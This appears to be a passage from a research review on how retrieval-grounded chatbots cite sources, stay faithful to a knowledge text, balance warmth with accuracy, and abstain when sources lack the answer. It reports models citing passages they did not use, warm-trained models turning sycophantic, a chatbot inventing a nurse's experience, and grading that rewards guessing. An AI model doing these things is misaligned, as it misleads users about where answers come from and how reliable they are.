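Liu and colleagues audited four commercial products in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They put 1,450 queries to each, from everyday Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and had 34 annotators check the replies. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (citation precision). Citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with how helpful people found the answers, so answers that seemed more useful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text is almost always supported, but it often doesn't address the question. The Tow Center and the broadcasters EBU and BBC have since audited newer assistants on news.

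Newer models do considerably better, at least the large ones. In *MMLongCite*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on 2,280 questions about long documents (supplied as page images), image collections and videos. The models had to cite the right page, image or frame. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Long documents: citation F1 | Long documents: correct answers | Video: citation F1 | Video: correct answers |
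|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 80.9 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 71.3 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 35.2 | 49.0 | 35.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44.0 | 38.3 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.9 | 35.2 | 22.5 | 66.3 |

These scores aren't comparable with ALCE's, because the task is different and in some ways harder. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered two-thirds of the video questions correctly but could rarely point to the frames that showed the answer. Gemma-4-E4B often cited the right frames but gave the wrong answer. So a developer can't infer the quality of a model's citations from the accuracy of its answers. Zhou and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT models because their interfaces accepted too few images per request.

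### The right document but the wrong passage

When a citation points to a long document, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. FullCite was designed to identify both the document and the sentence, and Yeginbergen and colleagues scored the two separately. Their document score is an F1 comparing the documents a model cites with those that annotators marked as correct. Their passage score measures how closely the wording of each quotation overlaps with the annotated evidence.

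When simply instructed to quote its evidence, Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for documents but only 6.2 for passages on the biomedical questions. On questions written by experts in 32 fields, it scored 56.4 for documents and 5.6 for passages. Replacing inexact quotations with the most similar text in the document raised the passage scores to 24.2 on the biomedical questions and 28.4 on the expert-written ones, still far below the document scores. Gemma-3-12B had a smaller gap on the biomedical questions, with 36.6 for documents and 28.8 for passages, and replacing inexact quotations lowered its passage score there.

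Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A document may support a claim in several places, and a model that quotes a supporting sentence other than the annotated one gets little credit. Choosing a document is also easier when there are only a few, and the questions in this study came with between 1.6 and 5 documents on average. Both models are small by current standards. Still, strict scoring alone is unlikely to explain a passage score of about 6, and a reader who relied on these quotations would often read the wrong text.

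### Whether the model used the passage it cites

All of these scores measure whether the cited passage backs the claim (citation support), not whether the model drew the claim from that passage (citation use).

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved passages contains the answer, Berlin. A model might take the answer from the passage and cite it, or it might produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite the passage because it matches. The two replies would be identical. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

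Whether the model actually used the cited passage may matter little to a reader when the passage is short and clear, because the reader can check the claim against it. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about law and medicine, where documents are complex and a quick check may miss something. Knowing that the model worked from the document gives the reader some reason to trust the answer, but if it worked from memory, the citation gives a false impression of how it arrived there. Some users do take citations as showing where an answer came from. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), one participant took a citation to imply that ChatGPT was giving the information because it had come from that source.

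Use is much harder to measure than support, because researchers have to change something and see what happens.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained specifically to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it questions that people had typed into Google, each with five passages from Wikipedia. The model usually attached its citations to short phrases, such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers then added the cited phrase, without any context, to the end of another document and ran the question again. A model that cites the document it drew on should ignore the addition, since the phrase alone contains no claim.

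The model produced the same statement again in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random (116 of 936 cases), 57% if the model had previously classed it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. This is good evidence that matching words influence where the model puts its citations.

It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. Command R+ first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, so it could read the answer in the right document and still cite the wrong one. The figure of "up to 57%" unfaithful citations in the paper's abstract is for specially altered documents, not for ordinary use. The researchers also acknowledge that the test assumes adding irrelevant text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization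 in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the experiment with a control that the original lacked.

**Changing the facts.** *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test. The procedure finds a value, such as a date, that occurs in both the answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and runs the question again. If the model now gives the false value, it used the passages, whereas if it gives the original value, it relied on memory. The procedure discards cases where the model gives both or neither, and excludes values that appear in the question. The test needs no human judgement, but it may underestimate use of the passages, because a model that would have followed an accurate passage might disregard one that contradicts what it learned in training.

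*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removes one retrieved document at a time and measures how much the answer and its citations change. It then labels each document as cited and influential, cited but not influential, influential but uncited, or neither cited nor influential. In its worked example, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, one cited document had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output.

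This measurement is crude. The threshold for "influential" is normally the median score for the question, so about half of the documents will qualify whatever the model does. A change of wording also counts as influence, even if the answer stays the same. When two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model needed one of them. The researchers switched this test off for their full run of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about eleven times as many passes through the model, so there is no overall rate to compare with the example.

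In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue that inputs and outputs alone can't settle the question, so they examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant sentence ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. After giving the answer, the model either opens a bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured the difference, d, between the model's scores for these two continuations.

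They then copied the values at one location inside the network from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured d again:

score = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant).

A score of 1 means that copying the values from the relevant run fully restored the citation, and a score of 0 means that it had no effect.

Many components contributed to citation, and none controlled it alone. Damaging one of them could reduce citation by more than 60%, but restoring any single one did little. The most informative location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the model's internal representation of this word differed depending on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Swapping that representation was enough to restore or break the citation. The representation of the answer had less effect than van Dort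 and Heuss would have expected if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there.

They could also adjust citations without much effect on the answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and left the correctness of answers almost unchanged. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of correctness. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model.

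The results may not carry over to harder tasks. Each document was one sentence, and an irrelevant sentence would usually be about something else, so matching names was enough to decide whether to cite. A model might do more than match names when that isn't enough, but Llama-3.1-8B did badly when it had to combine several documents. It cited exactly the required ones for 0.1% of 6,808 questions, and strengthening the same components raised this only to 2.4%.

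### What citations do to readers

A citation helps readers only if they check it or reasonably expect it to pass a check. Two controlled experiments show that most people don't check citations but are affected by them anyway.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences if they were longer. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations throughout. Some participants were shown web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others were shown random pages from earlier participants' questions.

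People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Because people were randomly assigned to the kind of answer they saw, the citations very likely caused the difference in trust.

Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, where checking meant only holding the mouse over the number to see the web address. They had less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants chose when to check, so it's unclear whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check. When participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the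 same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation. The study also can't show whether extra trust led anyone into error, since it didn't control whether the answers were right.

Kim and colleagues did control this. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers recorded whether each person's final answer agreed with Theta's.

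| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with the wrong answers at first because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Links made people more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. Explanations made them more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike.

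The benefit was limited, however. Even with links and no explanation, more than two-thirds of people went along with the wrong answer. People clicked a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Here too, people chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants clicked more. In an earlier part of the study, where 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, the click rate was 63.8%, so people seem to check much more when a researcher is listening.

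The two experiments don't really conflict. Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who followed one could usually discover Theta's mistake. Ding and colleagues showed that useless citations also increase trust. Neither tested the worst case, a wrong answer with citations chosen to look convincing. Kim and colleagues suggest that bad links could make such an answer look more trustworthy, and Ding and colleagues' result makes this plausible.

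Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better reply. In seven weeks they collected over 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes. To see what people preferred, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses. They added features of the replies to the model, such as the number of citations. A positive coefficient for a feature means that replies with more of it won more often than the chatbots' strengths would predict.

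The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.21. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had nearly the same coefficient, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These votes come from real users asking questions they cared about, which is less true of the data from either experiment. But the citations were not assigned at random. People also preferred longer replies, which have room for more claims and citations, so some of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for detail. The voters may also not have opened the cited pages, and if so they couldn't tell supporting citations from irrelevant ones. Whatever the reason, a developer who trained a chatbot on votes like these would reward it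 for adding citations, almost regardless of whether they support anything.

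## Keeping a reply conversational without leaving the source

A reply can be fully supported by K and accurately cited but still be a poor response to the user. Under FaithDial's conversation rule, the bot should rephrase K instead of copying it, respond to what the user has just said, ask follow-up questions and invite the user's opinions. It must also avoid inventing a personal life, which the human wizards often did to make their replies friendly.

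The philosopher Paul Grice described what people expect of each other in conversation as a set of maxims. Three of these maxims are that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), and keep to what is relevant (relation). The attribution rule is a version of the maxim of quality, with K as the only permitted evidence, but it doesn't ensure that a reply is relevant or gives the right amount of information.

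*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of both failures, from models with the control codes described earlier. In one conversation about unicycles, a user mentions having no sense of balance and finding even a bicycle hard. The model replies that unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking, which K supports but which ignores the user's remark. In another, a user asks when a chemist made Chanel's first perfume. The model repeats a whole sentence about how Chanel felt the time was right for a scent that would capture the flapper and the spirit of the 1920s, which is more than the user asked for and makes the date hard to find. The same type of model without control codes answered "he was making it in the 1920s".

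### What faithful replies contain besides information

FaithDial's editors tried to satisfy all three maxims at once. To see how, Dziri and colleagues had people label the speech acts in 500 edited replies, meaning what each part does, such as informing, asking or acknowledging. About 78% of the faithful replies gave factual information, usually mixed with something else. The paper reports that 18.3% acknowledged what the seeker had said, 35.5% asked a follow-up question and 36.2% offered an opinion tied to K, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all the faithful replies or only of the informative ones. In the original Wizard of Wikipedia, by contrast, 98.9% of the faithful replies did little except inform.

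The original wizards did share opinions and anecdotes, but mostly in replies that counted as hallucinated, so their faithful replies were plainer. A developer who trained a chatbot only on the faithful replies would teach it to lecture users rather than converse with them.

One edited reply shows how an editor can turn a dry source into conversation. K defined homebrewing as brewing beer on a small scale for personal, non-commercial purposes. The editor wrote that it was interesting that the seeker had done some homebrewing, and asked, "So you just brew enough for yourself?" This acknowledges the seeker, uses the definition and invites an answer. Strictly, K doesn't support the word "interesting", because a definition doesn't imply an opinion, but the word doesn't misinform anyone.

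Clarifying questions can also introduce unsupported content, for instance by asking which of two editions of a handbook the user means when K mentions only one. *RAC* (2026), which describes a system for asking clarifying questions during search, reports that even a model trained for the task tended to include details absent from the retrieved passages. *TalkFa* (2026), a collection of Farsi conversations, addresses this by applying the attribution rule to every turn. Each informal dialogue follows a Wikipedia paragraph, every turn has a reference to that paragraph, and two annotators checked that no turn introduced anything beyond it.

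### Copying and rephrasing

The easiest way to stay within K is to copy it, which FaithDial's editors could not do. To check how far they had rephrased, Dziri and colleagues used two measures that Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, had devised for news summaries. A program goes through the reply and marks the longest runs of words that also occur in the source. If the reply has n words and the copied runs have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, then

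coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) / n

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / n.

Coverage is the share of the reply's words that come from the source. Density squares the length of each copied run, so it is higher when the copied words come in long runs.

Suppose that K is "The stone bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry", and compare three replies of 11 words.

| Reply | Copied runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
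| Yes, the stone bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry. | 10 | 91% | 9.1 |
| Yes, in 1931 a stone bridge opened and replaced the ferry. | 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 91% | 1.8 |
| Yes, a ferry opened in 1931 and replaced the stone bridge. | 2, 5, 3 | 91% | 3.5 |

The first two replies have the same coverage, but only the first is a straight copy. FaithDial and the older Wizard of Wikipedia also have similar coverage, but density is always low in FaithDial and often high in Wizard of Wikipedia. The third reply uses the same words as the others but is false, so neither measure can replace an attribution check.

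Rephrasing can also introduce errors. When the FaithDial team analysed the editors' techniques, the most common combination, in about 26% of the replies examined, was to shorten the source, substitute words and change the sentence structure. Editors also drew inferences. In one of the researchers' examples, "she finished some of her work" is rephrased to say that she left part of it undone. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. A listener assumes that the speaker is following the maxim of quantity and would have said "all" if it were true. But the inference does not follow logically, because someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it. The researchers therefore count this step as faithful rephrasing even though their own formal definition of faithfulness rules it out.

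*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that replies containing more text copied from the source had fewer hallucinations. Training a model to copy more improved its results on FaithEval, a test of whether models stick to the text they are given, by 12.2% to 24.5%. The paper also argues that copied text is its own evidence, since a reader can find it in the source. This is useful when exact wording matters, as in a contract or a dosage instruction, but less so in ordinary conversation. Copying also does not make a reply relevant.

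### The trade-off between attribution and responsiveness

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) studied the conflict between attribution and responsiveness in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*. They scored attribution with an entailment classifier. They scored responsiveness, which they call specificity, by the probability that DialoGPT, a model trained on conversations, assigned to the reply as the next turn.

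Either score is easy to raise alone. Repeating K word for word gives the best attribution score, and letting DialoGPT answer without K gives the best responsiveness score. The researchers scaled the scores so that each extreme gets 1 on its own measure and 0 on the other. They then deleted some words from the input of a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Deleting words from the conversation history raised attribution and lowered responsiveness, and deleting words from K did the opposite.

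They next tested whether a model does better on both if it plans its reply first. The plan was a list of keywords, a set of features such as the type of speech act and the emotion, or both. In some versions, a second model then edited the plan up to nine times to make it more like the plans behind high-scoring replies.

Editing the plans improved automatic scores but rarely improved human ratings. In one conversation about iguanas, the reply based on the first plan began "i'm not sure, but i do know" and gave a fact about their length. After editing, the reply began with "yes" and gave the same fact. DialoGPT favours short, bland replies, which may explain the change, but the edit replaced an admission of ignorance with a confident answer.

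Three people judged each model's replies in 100 conversations. They rated responsiveness from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to a 0–1 range, and said whether K fully supported the "world knowledge" in the reply.

| Model | Attribution, automatic | Responsiveness, automatic | Attribution, human | Responsiveness, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.639 | 0.385 | 0.880 | 0.761 |
| T5 with control codes | 0.862 | 0.297 | 0.907 | 0.718 |
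| T5 with a keyword plan | 0.595 | 0.368 | 0.873 | 0.770 |

The model with control codes scored best on attribution and worst on responsiveness in both the automatic measures and the human ratings, but the differences were much smaller in the human ratings. Those ratings have standard errors of about 0.02, so they are only weak evidence of a trade-off between attribution and responsiveness. The keyword plan also did not significantly outperform plain T5 in the human ratings, which gives little reason to plan. Chawla and colleagues regard the value of planning as an open question.

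The wording of the attribution question probably matters a great deal here. In the AIS study, where raters considered all the information in a reply, control codes more than doubled the share of T5's replies that K supported. In another study, where raters considered only world knowledge, the two models scored almost the same. The studies used different samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that control codes work largely by removing personal remarks.

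A similar conflict arises when newer chat models choose each word. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found that models copy the source text if they always pick the most probable word, and depart from it more if they pick at random among the likely ones. On FaithDial conversations, picking at random raised the diversity of Llama-2-7B's wording from 31.4 to 36.2, but lowered the model's faithfulness, as scored by one automatic judge, from 86.9 to 75.3.

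Their alternative, CoDe, has the model predict each word w twice, once from the conversation H alone and once from H and K together. It then combines the two predictions:

p(w) ∝ p(w | H) × (p(w | H, K) / p(w | H))^α.

When α is 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction with K, and a lower α gives more weight to its prediction without K. CoDe raises α when K changes the prediction a lot or makes the model more confident, which tends to happen at names, dates and other facts. Elsewhere, the model can phrase things more freely. CoDe also favours words close in meaning to those in K. It raised Llama's diversity score to 35.6 and its faithfulness score to 90.8, but a third measure of expressiveness did not change.

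Better training data can also reduce the conflict. Raters found hallucination in 55.8% of the replies from a T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and 23.2% of those from one trained on FaithDial. They also scored the FaithDial model's faithful replies higher for cooperativeness (3.63 against 2.97 on a four-point scale) and for engaging the user (2.33 against 1.72). But the benefit did not fully carry over to TopicalChat, a collection with different sources and a chattier style. The FaithDial model hallucinated less there than a T5 trained on TopicalChat, but scored lower for cooperativeness (3.07 against 3.53) and engagement (2.20 against 2.56).

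### Invented experience and small talk

Rashkin and colleagues distinguish chatbots meant to be engaging from those meant to be informative, and argue that an informative one should share only what a reader can verify. That excludes opinions and invented traits, even in harmless personal remarks such as "I love dogs, too!" They found first-person wording in 44% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies used for training.

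The restrictions reduced relevance only slightly. Raters scored plain T5 at 4.84 out of 5 for relevance, 3.66 for faithfulness and 2.82 for objectivity. With control codes, the scores were 4.66, 4.64 and 4.53. When the system also generated up to ten replies, stopping when one passed its automatic checks, relevance was 4.82, close to plain T5's score. Faithfulness and objectivity were still much higher than plain T5's, at 4.42 and 4.30.

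However, the researchers detected personal remarks by searching for words such as "I" and "my". This test also catches "I don't know" and "I'm just your virtual bot", both of which FaithDial encourages. It misses opinions without a pronoun, such as "Green is so nice to have", which a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia produced.

The case for allowing small talk is that much of it, such as "Sorry to hear that", makes no factual claim that a source could support or contradict. A chatbot that required a source for such remarks could not offer sympathy to a user who mentioned a bereavement. Chawla and colleagues' raters followed this reasoning by judging only world knowledge, and so did the FaithDial team by asking editors to express sympathy.

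Invented experience is different because the user may rely on it. In one of FaithDial's test conversations, one speaker asks whether the other has considered becoming a paramedic. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia replied, "I'm a nurse and I know a lot about EMS" (emergency medical services), and added that working in a hospital can be tiring. Someone considering the career could take this as first-hand advice. A model trained on FaithDial said that it was a bot and could not be a paramedic, then described the job using the source text, K.

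A sympathetic reply can also contain a factual claim. A chatbot might tell a user who is terrified of sharks, "don't worry, attacks are very rare". This is kind and probably true, but a source that only defines surfing doesn't support it, and the user may decide to swim because of it. A sensible rule would therefore let chatbots express concern without a source but require support for any factual reassurance.

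### Warmth and accuracy in recent models

Recent research suggests that a warm style can make models less accurate, though it mostly tests answers from memory rather than from a supplied source. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

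The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and the warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their replies were shorter, but the average gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did about as well as the originals or better, so training on these conversations was not enough to cause the errors. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), also tested two models that were simply instructed to be warm. Their accuracy also fell, but by less and not as consistently.

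Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of these declines. They trained three small models, with about 8 billion parameters each, on chatbot conversations in either the original or a warm tone. Both versions often did worse than the same models before this training. On general knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 2, 5 and 14 points with the original tone and by 6, 9 and 5 points with the warm one, so the warm tone led to a larger drop for two models and a smaller drop for the third.

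Much less changed when the training examples resembled the test questions. Warm training then lowered general knowledge scores by at most 3 points. But all three warm models did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained to match their tone to the task, such as being direct about mathematics and warm about distress, did better on this test in every case. Shi and colleagues therefore make a good case that some of the damage comes from unsuitable training data, but their results suggest that constant warmth does harm as well. The two studies' results may also differ because small models lose abilities more easily in training.

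Giving more recent models a role has had only a small effect on fabrication. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' answers to the same requests with and without a role such as cardiologist. A model judge checked for specific details, such as studies and statistics, that nothing in the conversation supported. Scores for avoiding such details rose by 0.91 points for GPT-5.4 and fell by 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.59 for Gemini 3 Flash. The roles were mostly about expertise, not warmth, so this is only indirect evidence about friendly chatbots.

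The roles lowered the models' scores much more for following explicit instructions on matters such as length, format and forbidden words. These scores fell by 17 to 30 points in all eight models. A role may interfere less with an instruction to use only K, but a developer who gives a chatbot a persona would need to test this.

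## Recognising that the sources do not hold the answer

To follow FaithDial's rule on ignorance, a chatbot first has to detect that K lacks the answer. This is difficult because a search nearly always returns text on the right topic with the right names in it.

Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to answer a question for lack of knowledge, to distinguish it from refusing a request on safety grounds. Tests of abstention go back at least to 2018, when the reading datasets SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC included questions that the accompanying text did not answer.

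### Kinds of unanswerable question

A question is unanswerable if the source does not contain the answer, even if the answer is known elsewhere. Several similar situations call for different handling. Suppose a chatbot answers from a set of web pages about the imaginary Alder Bridge.

| Situation | User's question | What the pages contain | Suitable handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer absent | What did the bridge cost? | Nothing about the cost | Admit ignorance |
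| Answer partly present | When did it open, and who designed it? | Only the opening date | Give the date and say that the designer is missing |
| Question ambiguous | When did it close for repairs? | Closures in 2019 and 2022 | Ask which closure the user means, or cover both |
| False premise | Why did it collapse in 1950? | A history with no collapse | Point out the mistaken assumption |
| Search failed | How long is it? | The length, on a page that the search missed | Search again before declining |

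A chatbot cannot tell from K alone whether the whole collection lacks an answer or the search missed it. Failed searches are common even in good systems. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes a system that came third of 38 at finding passages in the contest on multi-turn conversations mentioned earlier. The paper examines the roughly one-fifth of answerable questions on which the system's search did worst. For 85.7% of these, or about one in six of all answerable questions, the top ten passages included none that annotators had marked as relevant.

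Conversation causes some of these failures. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that require several facts and had a simulated user reveal them one clue at a time. Averaged over ten models and seven search methods, answer quality was 11.7% lower than when the user asked the whole question at once, even though the search used everything the user had said so far. In some systems, rephrasing the question as a series of clues led the search to worse passages. In others, the search found the evidence but the model failed to combine it across turns, so searching again can help only in the first case.

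### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficient context in terms of only the question, Q, and the retrieved text, C. The context is sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right sort, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace.

Sufficiency requires only that the text supports some answer, whereas attribution concerns whether it supports one particular reply. A developer can therefore check sufficiency before the model has written anything. As with attribution, the text doesn't have to be correct, so a page that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient.

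The definition allows a reader to combine facts but not to invent links between them. A text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for answering where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also names his mother as Alice and states that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles that the country is France.

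Sufficient context doesn't always justify a single answer, because the question may be ambiguous. If a user asks what sport Mia plays, and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count the text as sufficient because it answers either reading of the question. The chatbot should still give both answers or ask which Mia the user means.

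The researchers used a language model as a judge to label large datasets. They first hand-labelled 115 questions paired with retrieved texts, choosing difficult cases in which the text often mentioned the right names without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. Without the example it matched 87%, and a program that only searched for the known correct answer matched 81%. With so few items, the judge's true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

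They then tested several models on three sets of questions. In one of these, MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four facts, 55.4% came with insufficient context. The models often answered even when the context was insufficient. In those cases, the strongest ones were right 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When they weren't right, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. With insufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but also got fewer questions right.

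The models abstained less often when they were given retrieved text. The share of questions on which they abstained fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is desirable, because the text answers many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any text on the topic makes a model more confident, whether or not the text contains the answer.

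Models gave correct answers without sufficient context for several reasons. Some questions were yes-or-no, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or combined part of it from the text with what it had learned. Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes, since they want a model to answer whenever the text and its learned knowledge are enough together. FaithDial's stricter rule would count them as failures. Developers therefore have to choose a standard before they can measure how often a chatbot abstains correctly.

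Because of these correct answers, the researchers advise against having a system abstain every time the context is insufficient. They instead combined the judge's label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system abstain if the combined score fell below a chosen level. On one dataset, at settings where the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answered few questions, this raised its accuracy on those questions by more than 10% compared with using the model's estimate alone. The label made no difference on MuSiQue, where the same model was right only 18.4% of the time.

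### When an answer is worth the risk

Any such system has to set the level of confidence at which it will answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tie this level to a scoring rule. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

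p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so to get the best score, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and otherwise abstain.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With a 0.8 chance, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If t is raised to 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points, and a model with a 0.8 chance should abstain. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The formula gives 3, as does *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a mathematical study of the same rule.

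*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule that multiplies every score by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. It also notes that all such rules give a model an incentive to abstain but don't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

Whether a chatbot that answers from sources should abstain also depends on what counts as a right answer. Suppose the scorer accepts only answers that K supports, and the chatbot estimates a 0.8 chance that K contains the answer and a 0.9 chance of reading it correctly. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so with t = 0.75 it should abstain. If the scorer instead accepts any true answer, a model with high confidence in a fact from its training should give it even when K is empty. A developer who wants to enforce FaithDial's rule on ignorance therefore has to penalise unsupported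 answers even when they are true.

### Whether grading encourages guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, which is the rule above with t = 0. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

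Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first because it scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini is less reliable. It answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

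The researchers propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would include the penalty for a wrong answer and an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

So far, models respond poorly to prompts that state a penalty for errors or a confidence threshold for answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated a penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but did not follow the threshold accurately. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the items at a threshold of 10%, where even an answer that is probably wrong can be worth giving. The same paper cites evidence that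 a plain instruction to abstain affects models more than the size of the penalty does. It also cites an experiment in which models made better choices when they handled the answer, their confidence in it and the expected score as separate steps.

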